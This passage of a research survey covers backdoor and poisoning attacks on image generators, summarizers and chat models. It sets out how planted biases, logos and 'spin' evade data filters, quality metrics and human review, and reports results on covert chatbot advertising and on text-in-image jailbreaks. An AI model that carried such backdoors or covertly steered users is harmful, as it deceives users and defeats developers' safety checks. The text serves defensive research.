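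Naseh and colleagues also ran an easier test, with a single prompt per bias and 1,000 random seeds, in which about 94 percent of the images were biased on average. The rates in the table, from 47 to 81 percent, better indicate what users would see. The researchers don't regard these lower rates as a failure, because users are more likely to notice a detail that appears every time.

The bias is also hard to remove with clean data. In tests with two of the biases, the bias rate stayed well above the clean model's even when the 400 poisoned images made up only 0.2 percent of the training data. Further training on as many as 50,000 clean images lowered the rate but did not bring it back to normal.

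All of these figures come from the October 2024 version, which gives a cost of $12 to $18, excluding training. Most of that is for generating the 400 poisoned images, and about $2.80 is for using a language model to write the prompts. The final version, *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models*, published at USENIX Security in August 2025, gives a cost of $10 to $15.

The versions also give different figures for the scale of the experiments. The abstract of the first version, *Injecting Bias in Text-To-Image Models via Composite-Trigger Backdoors* (June 2024), gives over a million generated images, and the final version's abstract gives over 200,000. The October version contains both numbers, so the million may be left over from the first version.

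### Logos that need no trigger

*Silent Branding Attack* (CVPR 2025) relies on a generator's tendency to reproduce whatever recurs in its training images, even if no caption mentions it. The researchers added logos to two image collections, one of general high-quality pictures and one of tarot cards, and fine-tuned the generator SDXL on them. SDXL could not draw these logos beforehand, so the rate at which they appear without the attack is close to zero, and almost any appearance is caused by the attack.

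When a quarter of the training images were poisoned with the logo, it appeared in 10.5 percent of the general model's pictures and 14.3 percent of the tarot model's. The rates rose to 25.6 and 21.3 percent with half the images poisoned, and to 45.0 and 39.7 percent with all of them.

That is a lot of poisoned data for a moderate result. The attack suits someone who publishes a whole dataset and hopes people will download it, as in the paper's scenario, but not someone who slips a few hundred pictures into a web crawl. With a trigger, the attack needs much less poisoned data. When the researchers tied the logo to certain words, poisoning 5 percent of the general collection produced rates of 45 to 49 percent.

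Poisoning barely changed the fidelity scores. Mean CLIP similarity was 0.314 for the model trained on the original general collection and 0.313 for the model trained on the poisoned version. For the tarot cards, the score for how well the output kept the artistic style fell from 0.880 to 0.872.

People also reviewed 25 poisoned and 25 original training images and were asked to reject any that were unsuitable for training or looked manipulated. They rejected about 0.5 to 1.5 percent of the images in both groups, so they could not tell the two apart. They easily spotted logos pasted in at random places. GPT-4o rejected somewhat more of the poisoned images than people did, but it rejected original images at a similar rate.

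This is good evidence that a person checking the dataset picture by picture would miss the logos, but weaker evidence that people who later use the generator would miss them. To test generated images, the researchers showed participants the logo and asked whether it was there, and the participants could see it. Nobody tested whether a user who has never heard of the logo would find it odd on a backpack. Naseh and colleagues likewise assume, without a user study, that people overlook other details as long as the picture contains everything they asked for.

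The logo can also spread to models trained on a poisoned model's output. When the researchers trained a fresh model this way, its logo rate was 43 percent when the poisoned model's was 51 percent, and 7 percent when the poisoned model's was 18 percent.

### Filtering the training data

Developers commonly filter training data by image–text similarity, which catches crude poisoning. If an attacker captions pictures of cats as dogs, the pairs score low and the filter drops them. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, from CVPR 2026, says existing attacks mostly use such mismatched pairs and introduces one whose captions still match their images. It adds nearly imperceptible noise to the image and rewords the caption without changing its meaning. According to the abstract, the attack succeeds at a high rate and evades mainstream defences, including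 commercial content filters.

The 2026 paper calls its attack the first on text-to-image models with consistent training pairs. That seems to depend on the definition, because the captions in *Silent Branding Attack* and in Naseh and colleagues' work also match their images. But in those two attacks, the payload is plainly visible in the training image and the caption doesn't mention it. In the 2026 attack, a person looking at the pair would see almost no sign of the payload. Its aim also differs, since the triggered model can produce harmful or inappropriate images that a user might well notice. The attack is more relevant to checks on training data than to checks on output.

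A stricter similarity threshold would not help much. Naseh and colleagues' image–caption pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and 78 percent of them passed the 0.3 cutoff that LAION-400M used. An attacker can discard the other 22 percent before anyone sees them. If a developer raised the cutoff to 0.33, about half of the pairs would still pass. The attacker would then have to generate around 800 images instead of 500, for less than $10 more. The developer would also lose every legitimate pair between 0.30 and 0.33.

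Logos are even harder for the filter to detect. Inserting one changed the similarity between image and caption by only 0.008 on average in both collections, and an attacker can start with images whose scores are already high.

Counting across the dataset looks more promising. Naseh and colleagues searched LAION-400M for captions with both of their trigger words and found 1,005 for the president, only one of which had an image of a bald president in a red tie. Adding 400 poisoned images would raise the share of such images from 0.1 percent to 29 percent. Anyone who counted bald presidents in red ties would easily notice the increase, but a developer would have to count a great many combinations to find this one.

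*Silent Branding Attack* reports an informal version of this idea that doesn't require naming the payload first. When GPT-4o was asked about several training images together, it could pick out the repeated logo, and it then kept finding the logo in later images. The researchers give no detection rate. They left efficient versions to future work because showing a large model long series of images takes a lot of computing.

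### How many images a defender needs

Attacks of this kind are hard to detect from a single picture. Suppose that 1 generator in 1,000 has the bald-president backdoor, and a user gets a picture of a bald president in a red tie. The attacked model produces such a picture 5.4 times as often as the clean one, so the probability that the user's generator has the backdoor rises only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 190.

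In ten pictures, a clean model would show the detail 1.2 times on average, and the attacked model 6.5 times. If the pictures are independent, a defender who flags any model that shows the detail in five or more of them would catch the attacked model 90 percent of the time and wrongly flag a clean one 0.4 percent of the time. A clean model shows old age much more often than this detail, so detecting the old-age bias as reliably takes about 60 pictures. Either test would cost a few dollars at most.

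But the calculation assumes that the defender already knows which words to try and which detail to count. Otherwise, the defender would have to search many combinations. For example, 1,000 nouns and 200 verbs form 200,000 pairs, which would require 2 million pictures at ten per pair. If 0.4 percent of pairs triggered a false alarm, there would be about 800 false alarms for every detail counted. Requiring stronger evidence would reduce that number, but the defender would need more pictures of each pair.

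The search is easier because some of the bias also appears in prompts that contain only one of the trigger words. Chen and Zhu similarly found that encoder backdoors disturb prompts without a trigger. For the professor, one of the two words alone raised the share of women from 15 to 60 percent, so a defender could find that bias by testing single words with about 10,000 pictures. For the bald president, the more effective word alone raised the rate only from 8.5 to 18.6 percent, and detecting that reliably would take more than 150 pictures per word.

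Naseh and colleagues tried a detection method themselves, but made the task easier by assuming the defender knows the trigger. They took the generator's internal representations of images from 200 prompts, half with both trigger words and half with one, and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters. For the top hat, the images from full-trigger prompts split 17 to 54 percent between the clusters in the attacked model and 39 to 38 percent in the clean one. For skin colour, they split 28 to 70 percent in the attacked model and 43 to 59 percent in the clean one. The splits are more uneven in the attacked models, but these pairs don't add up to 100 percent and the paper gives no detection rate, so it's hard to say how well the method would work.

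Cai and colleagues used Naseh and colleagues' method to build 17 poisoned models, with planted details such as moustaches, cowboy hats and sleeve tattoos. They then had an image-reading model look for recurring details in a small set of images. Their detector treats a detail as planted if it appears at least three times and the share of images containing it exceeds the expected share by more than 60 percentage points.

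Average accuracy was 68 percent with three images, 79 percent with five and 92 percent with ten. Facial features were the hardest, at 73 percent with ten images. OpenBias, an earlier tool for finding ordinary biases, averaged 31 percent across the only two of the five categories for which it had a score.

These results are probably optimistic because human annotators had removed ambiguous images and the planted details appeared in nearly 90 percent of the poisoned models' output. The defender still has to pick a prompt that contains the trigger. Cai and colleagues report accuracy and F1, but no separate false alarm rate for clean models.

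The 60-point threshold is a bigger problem. If the clean model's rate is the expected share, the dark-skinned doctor, at 62.6 points, is the only one of the six biases in the table above that exceeds the threshold. The female professor falls just short at 59.9, and the old-age bias rose by only 25. With small samples, these would sometimes exceed the threshold by chance, but an attacker who keeps the rate moderate, as Naseh and colleagues recommend, would often escape detection.

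### Telling a planted bias from an ordinary one

BlackMirror's persistence check can flag a clean generator as backdoored, because clean generators also repeat details that nobody planted. Comparing the generator with a clean copy of the same model makes planted details easier to identify, since the unplanted ones also recur in the clean copy's images. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned version of an open model can usually get the original for this comparison. Customers of a commercial service have no clean copy to use, particularly if the company itself is the attacker.

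Even without a clean copy of the model, the attack might be detectable from its trigger. A model's ordinary biases should mostly depend on single words, whereas this backdoor makes a detail much more common when two words appear together. A rough test using the October 2024 figures is to subtract, for each bias, the higher of the two one-word rates from the rate with both trigger words. The difference is never above 12 percentage points in the clean models. In the attacked models, it is between 26 and 47 points for five of the six biases. It is only 9 points for the female professor, because that bias also appeared often in prompts with only one trigger word.

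The one-word and two-word prompts came from partly different sources, so comparing them is imprecise. Six cases are also too few to set a threshold, and the test can't detect a logo that appears without a trigger. An unknown company's logo is suspicious if it keeps appearing on unrelated objects, but a famous one is less so, because ordinary training data includes many images of people in branded T-shirts.

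Repairing a model also raises the question of what is normal. Cai and colleagues retrained their poisoned models to favour alternatives to each detected detail, such as hair instead of a bald head. The average rate of the planted details fell from nearly 90 percent to between 12 and 20 percent, depending on which of three image-reading models they used to count them. Mean CLIP similarity on ordinary captions was 0.3228 before the repair and 0.3220 after it, so that score alone could not be used to tell the poisoned model from the repaired one.

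For age, two of the three image-reading models measured a rate of zero after the repair. Cai and colleagues treat lower rates as better, but a generator that never draws people of a certain age is also biased. The sensible target is the rate the generator would have had without the attack, which for some details is far from zero.

Some biases would also be difficult to count. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, plant a bias that has no explicit visual feature. It is a general tendency that appears differently in each picture, so a defender can't check for it with a yes/no question, as they could for a red tie. They would have to compare whole sets of images without knowing what should differ.

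Even a perfect comparison would show only that the distribution had changed. Naseh and colleagues point out that the same technique could correct a bias, for example by making pictures of a profession more representative. A developer who did this would produce the same statistics as an attacker who made the model depict doctors as dark-skinned. To tell them apart, one would need to know who added the images to the training data and whether they disclosed it.

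## Summarizers that stay accurate and take the attacker's side

A request for a summary leaves details open, as a prompt for a picture does. Two people can summarize the same article accurately and give readers different impressions, because each chooses which facts to mention and how to word them. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) showed that an attacker can control this choice. They built summarizers that behave normally unless an article mentions a particular name, in which case the summary is flattering, insulting or otherwise slanted. They describe this "spin" as the first attack to exploit tasks where one input can have several plausible outputs.

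### Two tasks that need not conflict

The main task is the one the user wants done, which is to turn an article x into a summary y. The attacker's second task is a yes/no test of the output:

m(y) = 1 if the summary has the property the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise

This predicate plays the same role as the harm test H described at the start. For many older backdoors the test was trivial, because the attacker wanted one fixed label or sentence and only had to look for it. Here the test needs a model, such as a sentiment classifier, because positive summaries of a football match and a budget share few words.

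Older backdoors in language models also caused mistakes. For example, a backdoored classifier might label a hostile review as positive whenever the trigger appears. A hostile review has only one correct label, so the attacker's label is wrong, and anyone who knows the right answer can see that. Write V(x) for the set of valid outputs for an input x. The attacker can avoid an error only if

some y in V(x) has m(y) = 1

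If a task has a single right answer, V(x) has one member, and the attacker can't change the output without making it wrong. A news article has many acceptable summaries, and some of them will usually suit the attacker. But some articles are so grim that no coherent summary of them is positive, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give this as one reason their attack often failed on individual articles.

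During training, a second model scores the summarizer's output for the property the attacker wants. The summarizer learns to score highly when the trigger is present, while still learning to summarize.

### ROUGE and BLEU

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured summary quality with ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words the two texts have in common. Each combines precision and recall into an F1 score, as in the detector tests above. BLEU, the equivalent for translation, measures how many of a translation's one- to four-word sequences also appear in a human translation, and penalizes translations that are too short.

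One of their test articles is about a lion that escaped from a wildlife park. A summarizer with an insulting spin wrote "A lazy lion has escaped from a national park in South Africa." The human summary has 20 words, if the possessive "s" counts as a word, and it contains 9 of the 12 words in the insulting one:

precision = 9/12 = 0.75

recall = 9/20 = 0.45

ROUGE-1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.45 / (0.75 + 0.45) ≈ 0.56

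The insulting summary scored 56 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The clean model's summary scored only 47.6, mostly because it was longer and used more words that weren't in the human summary. Without the word "lazy", the insulting summary would have scored 58, and calling the lion "young" instead of "lazy" would have lowered the score by the same 2 points.

ROUGE penalizes additions slightly, unlike a score based on questions about the prompt. But it penalizes every word the human writer didn't use, and most of those words are harmless. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that neither ROUGE nor BLEU measures truthfulness or coherence.

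### What the spin costs

Most of the experiments used BART-base, a summarizer with 140 million parameters, and XSum, a collection of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. The table compares the original model with the spun one on inputs that contain the trigger. The quality score is ROUGE-1 for summaries and BLEU for translations.

| Model | Trigger | Property the attacker wants | Quality score | Outputs with the property |
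|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | Bolshevik | positive | 41.7 → 40.2 | 41.2% → 65.3% |
| BART-base | Bolshevik | toxic | 41.7 → 40.3 | 31.3% → 48.9% |
| BART-base | Bolshevik | implies "success" | 41.7 → 38.8 | 14.6% → 43.4% |
| BART-base | Twitter | positive | 41.7 → 39.3 | 41.2% → 69.5% |
| BART-base | David Attenborough | positive | 41.7 → 41.0 | 41.2% → 49.6% |
| BART-large | Bolshevik | positive | 45.1 → 42.9 | 41.2% → 61.0% |
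| Marian, German to English | UdSSR | chosen sentiment | 39.4 → 32.1 | 31.2% → 53.6% |

The third row uses an entailment classifier, which judges whether one text supports a given statement, here the single word "success".

The paper reports an overall gain of 20–30% on the second task, which in the tables means percentage points. That range describes the better results. Among 15 triggers for positive summaries, eight produced gains of 22 to 30 points and seven produced only 8 to 11. The stronger spins also lowered ROUGE-1 more, by 1.5 to 2.4 points, compared with typically less than 1 for the weaker ones. On a collection of articles from 38 news publishers, the gain was only 2.5 points.

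A fall of 1.5 points in the average could reflect a larger fall in the summaries that changed. In the first row, about 24 percent of summaries became positive, and if all the loss came from those, they lost about 6 points on average. Even a 6-point loss would be hard to notice in a single summary, because scores vary between articles. The clean model, for example, scored 47.6 on the lion article and 32.1 on one about a Scottish mining town. The spun BART-large also scored higher than the clean BART-base, so someone picking the model with the higher ROUGE score would pick the one with the backdoor.

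Translation quality fell much more than summary quality. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute this to the texts being short, so that changing one word can alter the meaning. The result also fits the condition above, since a sentence has fewer valid translations than an article has valid summaries.

In one case, the researchers counted how many summaries both scored well on ROUGE and carried the spin, which the averages don't show. They were using a spun model to produce training data for another model, and kept only summaries that the sentiment classifier scored at 0.5 or more and that had a ROUGE-1 of at least 30. Of 204,045 training articles, 79,960 (about 39 percent) yielded such a summary. The attack didn't cause all of these, because the clean model's summaries were already positive 41 percent of the time.

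The rates for the payload are probably somewhat too high. In the summarization tests, the classifier that guided the training also measured the result, so a summarizer could score well by learning that classifier's quirks. The classifier also measures the tone of the whole summary, not what the summary implies about the trigger. One of the positive summaries was "A badass lion has escaped", and it's not clear that this would improve anyone's reputation.

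When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov spun GPT-2, which continues a text instead of summarizing it, the share of positive outputs rose from 48 to 94 percent. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, rose only from 26.3 to 29.4. Yet one sample passage uses "fantastic" four times, which a human reader would surely find odd. They did not test whether people believe such text, leaving that to future work.

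### Finding the trigger

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also proposed a defence that needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The defender doesn't have to know what the attacker wants, but does need a list of candidate triggers. They think such a list is realistic for propaganda, which usually targets named people, companies or products.

1. The defender inserts a candidate name into each article in a test collection and summarizes both versions.
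2. A separate model turns the summaries into embeddings, and the defender measures the distance between each pair.
3. The defender averages the distances for each name and looks for a name with an unusually large average.

If x is the average distance for a name, M is the median over all names, and MAD is the median distance of the names from M, the defence flags a name when

(x − M) / (1.4826 × MAD) > 2.24

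The factor 1.4826 makes MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the distances follow a normal distribution. Medians are useful here because one extreme name barely affects them.

The researchers tested three models with different spins, all triggered by "Twitter", against a list of 40 names from the Fortune 500. The defence identified the trigger and the spun model. "Facebook" also scored high on a spun model, probably because its meaning is close to the trigger's.

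Three models and one trigger are little evidence, and the researchers give no false positive rate for clean models. If the distances for harmless names followed a normal distribution, about 1.25 percent of them would exceed the threshold. With 40 names, a clean model would then have roughly a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The defence also has to process the whole test collection again for every name, so 40 names would require over 450,000 summaries for the 11,332 test articles in XSum. The list would still not cover an attack on a politician or a new product.

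An attacker could try to evade the defence by training the model to keep its summaries closer to the originals. According to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, this also weakens the spin.

Some of the spun models could be detected even without the trigger. On a collection of patents, the clean summarizer's output was positive 84 percent of the time, but the spun one's was positive only 44 percent of the time on texts without the trigger. ROUGE-1 fell by only 0.7. A defender with a clean copy could detect the change by comparing the right property, in this case how often the output is positive, as with the damaged text encoders that Chen and Zhu studied.

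### Slanted opinions in chatbots

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study on a chat model, Llama 2 7B, in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*. They assume the attacker built the model and controls all its training. The topics were abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI, and some backdoors responded to the topic itself instead of a special word. GPT-5-nano scored how negative each answer was, from 0 to 1.

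The clean model scored 0.13. When the aim was a negative slant, the most effective attack raised the score to between 0.45 and 0.53, depending on the topic and the amount of poisoned data. Attacks aiming for a positive slant hardly worked, lowering the score to 0.10 at best. The model was already so positive about these topics that the score had little room to fall, so this result doesn't show that chatbots resist positive slants in general.

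Das and colleagues measured usefulness with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The clean model got 46 percent right, and under the most effective attack the average score was the same. Someone who chose a model by its benchmark score would therefore have no reason to reject the slanted one. But the score is weak evidence of whether the slanted answers were any good, because each MMLU question has one right answer and a model can't add spin without making a mistake.

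The researchers then tested two existing defences without giving them the trigger. One retrains the model to make its internal activity more consistent from layer to layer. The other, CleanGen, compares the model's next-word probabilities with those of a trusted model and replaces suspicious words. Both reduced the slant, but they conclude that such defences either substantially damage the model's general ability or require a lot of extra computing.

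### Advertising in useful answers

A company that runs a chatbot can slant its answers without a backdoor by instructing the model to favour a product. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google has shown ads in its AI Overviews on desktop since May 2025 and that OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. An ad can be an attack of the kind discussed here if it passes for impartial advice, but not if users recognize it as an ad. Researchers have tested several of these disguised ads on people.

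Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that mentions products in its answers when they seem relevant. In a sample of 1,000 real chat requests, 433 of the answers contained the product. The chatbot's scores on six standard benchmarks barely changed. The largest drops were 2.6 percentage points on coding and 2.4 on MMLU, and two scores rose slightly. But when GPT-4o graded open-ended conversations, it gave the advertising version lower scores in every category. A grader that reads the whole answer may therefore detect a problem that tests of correctness miss, though its lower scores don't show that the problem is advertising.

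The same researchers had 179 people use the chatbot without ads, with unlabelled ads, or with a "Sponsored" link beside answers that contained ads. Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads more credible and helpful than answers without ads. Between 67 and 88 percent of people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. One participant wrote that "it was just giving suggestions." About half of the people in the labelled groups said they hadn't noticed the link. Each combination of model and condition had only about 30 people, so small differences in ratings are unreliable.

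Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran a much larger experiment that measured choices as well as opinions. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The software had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored all promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

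| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

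Accuracy was low mainly because people didn't notice anything. Only 22.3 percent of those who used the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and their accuracy was 80 percent. The study doesn't report what share of people were persuaded and noticed nothing, but the limits from the first section give a range. Since 61.2 percent chose a sponsored book and 77.7 percent reported no bias, between 39 and 61 percent did both. Some of them would have chosen a sponsored book anyway.

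With the labels, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell only from 61.2 to 55.5 percent, which was not a statistically significant change, even though the participants had also received a warning in advance. Telling the model to hide its persuasion lowered the share more, apparently because the model then favoured those books less strongly.

Salvi and colleagues tested whether participants valued the books they had chosen by offering each person a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. Participants also rated the chatbots above the search page for overall satisfaction, whether or not the chatbot was steering them. By these measures, the persuasive chatbot served its users as well as the neutral one. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage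 points in the persuasion conditions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

Choosing the sponsored books at random makes this a clean test of persuasion, but it also makes the persuasion look less harmful, because the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others. A real seller might well pay to promote something worse or more expensive. *Just Ask for a Table* repeats an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which the user's loss is easy to measure. In that experiment, a majority of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after being gently instructed to.

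A fact-checker would miss most of the steering because false claims about the sponsored books were rare. The techniques most closely linked to choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. The persuasive chatbot also wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. Each sentence might be defensible, so the payload is largely in how the descriptions differ.

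That difference suggests that a partial remedy is to make the model treat the options alike. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four requests that a user could add to a question about flights. The most effective, asking for a table, cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero across two from OpenAI. This helps only when the user suspects there may be something to compare, and it would be less useful against a slanted summary of one article.

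Researchers are also beginning to score the two sides of such answers separately. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a comparison of chatbot ads based on human preferences, describes NaiAD, a dataset of 58,999 answers that contain ads. It includes separate scores for an answer's value to the user and to the advertiser. With both scores for the same answer, researchers can calculate the joint success rate directly.

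### Translations with something added

None of these studies isolates how an addition alone affects a text's quality score. Research on translation metrics comes closer. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) contains 36,476 test cases for such metrics, including 999 for additions. Each case has a source sentence, a human reference translation, a good translation and a worse one. A metric passes if it scores the good translation higher than the worse one.

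To make an addition, the researchers deleted a phrase from the source sentence and from the reference, then translated both the full and the shortened source. The translation of the full sentence then contains something that the shortened source doesn't. In one example, the longer text mentions a cruise "to interesting cities on the Danube" and the shorter one mentions only a cruise. The added words read fluently and fit the context, as a competent attacker's would. For omissions, the researchers kept the full source and treated the shorter translation as the worse one.

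In the follow-up, also called *ACES*, Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023) tested 33 metrics. They report a score for each type of error:

τ = (cases passed − cases failed) / (all cases)

It runs from −1 to 1, and a tie counts as a failure. The share of cases passed is (1 + τ)/2, which is easier to read:

| Metric | How it works | Additions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | compares word embeddings with the reference | 94% | 88% |
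| BLEU | counts word sequences shared with the reference | 87% | 71% |
| CometKiwi | learned from human ratings, no reference | 77% | 96% |
| XCOMET-Ensemble | learned from human ratings, uses the reference | 66% | 89% |
| GEMBA-MQM | asks GPT-4 to mark errors | 52% | 64% |
| MetricX-23 | learned from human ratings, uses the reference | 49% | 78% |
| XCOMET-XXL | learned from human ratings, uses the reference | 44% | 71% |
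| Average of all 33 | | 62% | 82% |

XCOMET-XXL's τ of −0.119 is almost identical to the −0.117 of a baseline that assigns random scores. BLEU beats every learned metric in the table on additions, even though it has nearly the worst overall result in the test and the learned metrics match human judgments better on most other kinds of error.

In *ACES*, BLEU can easily separate the two translations because the reference lacks the added phrase and the translations are otherwise nearly the same, so the extra words lower the score of the worse one. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's summarizer called the lion lazy, the word also lowered the ROUGE score, but nobody could have identified that effect from the score alone. To use word overlap as reliably as in *ACES*, a defender would need an almost identical output without the payload, and could then compare the two outputs directly.

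The failure of the learned metrics is harder to explain. They may be insensitive to additions, or they may score longer sentences higher, perhaps because deleting a phrase can leave the shorter sentence slightly unnatural. A bias toward longer sentences would lower their results on additions and raise them on omissions, which matches the table. The test can't separate the two explanations, but a metric with either fault would be a poor detector of payloads.

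Newer metrics have improved only partly. *Remedy* (2025) introduces a family of metrics that learn which of two translations people prefer, as reward models do. The 9-billion-parameter version scored best overall on the *ACES* tests among the metrics compared. It passed about 75 percent of the addition tests and 93 percent of the omission tests, while BLEU passed 88 percent of the addition tests. A 2-billion-parameter version that uses no reference translation passed about 53 percent of the addition tests, little better than chance.

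Some metrics mark the words that seem to be wrong, which would be more useful against a payload than a lower score for the whole text. *In the Blind* (2026) compares the errors marked by one of these metrics, xCOMET, with those marked by people in 542 translated documents. xCOMET found 45.8 percent of the errors that people had marked, and only 19.8 percent of its flags overlapped with one. These figures cover all kinds of error, so it could do better or worse on additions alone. In *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*, Moghe and colleagues (2025) also conclude that metrics of this type need considerable improvement, but they still recommend labelling errors over giving a single score, and designing metrics that explicitly use the source sentence.

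## Images whose harm lies in their written text

Image generators can write words on signs, labels and screens in their pictures, and these words can make a harmless scene harmful. For example, a picture might show a lake with thin, cracked ice and a sign that reads "Safe for skating". The scene and the words are each harmless on their own, but anyone who believed the sign could drown.

This kind of picture is hard to filter because the harm depends on both the scene and the words. The ice can be thin or thick, and the sign can say that skating is safe or dangerous, but only thin ice with a "safe" sign is a threat. A filter that looks only at the scene has to treat both pictures of thin ice alike, so it either lets the harmful one through or also blocks a useful warning. A filter that reads only the words has to treat both "safe" signs alike, even though the one beside thick ice is harmless.

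The person who asks for such an image is often the attacker, and the victim is whoever sees it later. In that case the prompt itself asks for the harmful combination, so a high score for fidelity to the prompt means the attacker succeeded, as it does in the jailbreak papers that use CLIPScore. A user could also receive the harmful text without asking for it, for example through a backdoor that adds a sign. CLIP similarity would hardly change in this second case, judging by the inserted patches in the BlackMirror tests.

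### Scenes and words that are safe on their own

*Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark for this problem, with 1,400 prompts covering hate speech, physical harm, fraud and pornography. GPT-4 wrote candidate prompts, and the researchers discarded any in which either the scene or the words were unsafe on their own. They ran the remaining prompts on nine image generators and had GPT-4o judge the results.

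The share of unsafe images ranged from 7.4 percent for Safe Latent Diffusion to 69.1 percent for OpenDalle. DALL·E 3 reached 68.2 percent, counting only the images that passed OpenAI's own filters. Since 76.9 percent passed, about 52 percent of all prompts gave the user an unsafe image.

Much of the difference in unsafe rates between generators comes from how accurately they render text. The four that most often got at least part of the text right also had the four highest unsafe rates, and Safe Latent Diffusion had the worst spelling. Even DALL·E 3 rendered the full text correctly only 8.6 percent of the time. A low unsafe rate from a generator of that period is therefore weak evidence of safety, and newer generators render text much more accurately.

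GPT-4o's labels matched human labels on 74.3 percent of a sample of 482 images, so the rates are rough and small differences between generators mean little.

Liu and colleagues also tested filters. For each unsafe prompt, they made four safe ones by removing or replacing either the scene or the words, so a filter that passes every prompt is right 80 percent of the time. The highest accuracy of any prompt filter was 80.3 percent, by OpenAI's moderation service on hate speech. On pornography, every prompt filter scored below 80 percent.

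Filters that look only at the image did slightly better. On hate speech, a classifier called Q16 was right 65.0 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for passing every image. On fraud, Q16 was only 1.3 percentage points more accurate than passing every image. The paper reports accuracy for these filters but not false positive rates.

Some of these failures occur even when a model sees all the evidence. A prompt describes both the scene and the words, so a language model that reads it has everything it needs in principle, but it still has to work out what the two would mean together in a picture. OpenAI's o1-preview reached only 71 percent, even with worked examples and instructions to reason in steps.

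### What an embedding leaves out

CLIP similarity is a poor test of which words appear on a sign. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) tried to stop Stable Diffusion 3 from writing offensive words, using two existing methods and one of their own, and then checked whether the model could still write harmless words. The accuracy figures below are F1 scores for the characters that text-reading software found in the images.

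| Change to the generator | Harmless words, accuracy | Offensive words, accuracy | CLIPScore, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | about 93 | 91.70 |
| AURA | 57.7 | 55.7 | 91.48 |
| Safe-CLIP | 65.8 | 60.1 | 91.34 |
| The researchers' own method | 60.0 | 69.1 | 91.30 |

The accuracy of harmless words fell by 24 to 32 points, while CLIPScore fell by less than half a point. Anyone who relied on CLIPScore would conclude that harmless requests came out as well as before. If garbled lettering lowers the score so little, changing "unsafe" to "safe" on a sign probably lowers it very little too.

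The table also shows a problem with the researchers' own method, which damaged harmless words more than offensive ones. Kumar and colleagues conclude the opposite by counting the character changes between the requested and the written text, so the result depends on the metric.

Combinations of objects cause a similar problem. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 51 pairs of things that are harmless alone but harmful together, such as a syringe and white powder, which suggest drug use. They found that CLIP places an image of such a pair near or between its harmless parts, and not necessarily close to descriptions of the harm.

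Many safety classifiers start from the same embedding. One that several research groups have tested, the multi-headed classifier, adds a small network for each category of harm to CLIP's image network. Jin, Weng and colleagues, in *JailbreakDiffBench*, ran it on 5,439 harmful and 6,000 harmless generated images of many kinds. Its results get worse as the harm depends less on what a single object looks like:

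| Kind of harm | Harmful images caught | Harmless images flagged | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many kinds, mostly visible in the scene | 53.5% | 4.2% | Jin and colleagues |
| Harmless objects that are harmful together | 21.5% | about 0.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Offensive words written in the image | 6–16% | not reported | Kumar and colleagues |

(The 0.7 percent isn't in the paper, but follows from its accuracy and recall figures.)

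The weakness persists in newer tests. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, had people rate 1,500 images from five open generators. Prompts for hate speech produced unsafe images 46.0 percent of the time, and prompts for stereotypes 43.6 percent. Moderation tools were usually right when they flagged an image, but they missed many harmful ones and could not effectively flag hate speech or stereotypes. Automatic quality scores were about the same for harmful and safe prompts, so they wouldn't have helped detect harm either.

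### Reading the words

The obvious remedy is to extract the text with character-recognition software and check it. Kumar and colleagues did this for images from five generators that they had prompted to write offensive words. This caught 50 to 91 percent of the images, compared with 27 to 46 percent for Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, which also uses CLIP. Since that filter caught some of the images, CLIP evidently detects some written words.

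Detection was best for FLUX, the generator that rendered text most clearly, and worst for SDXL. Clearer text therefore makes these images more harmful but also easier to detect. The software still misses some text, including words with small spelling mistakes that people can easily read past.

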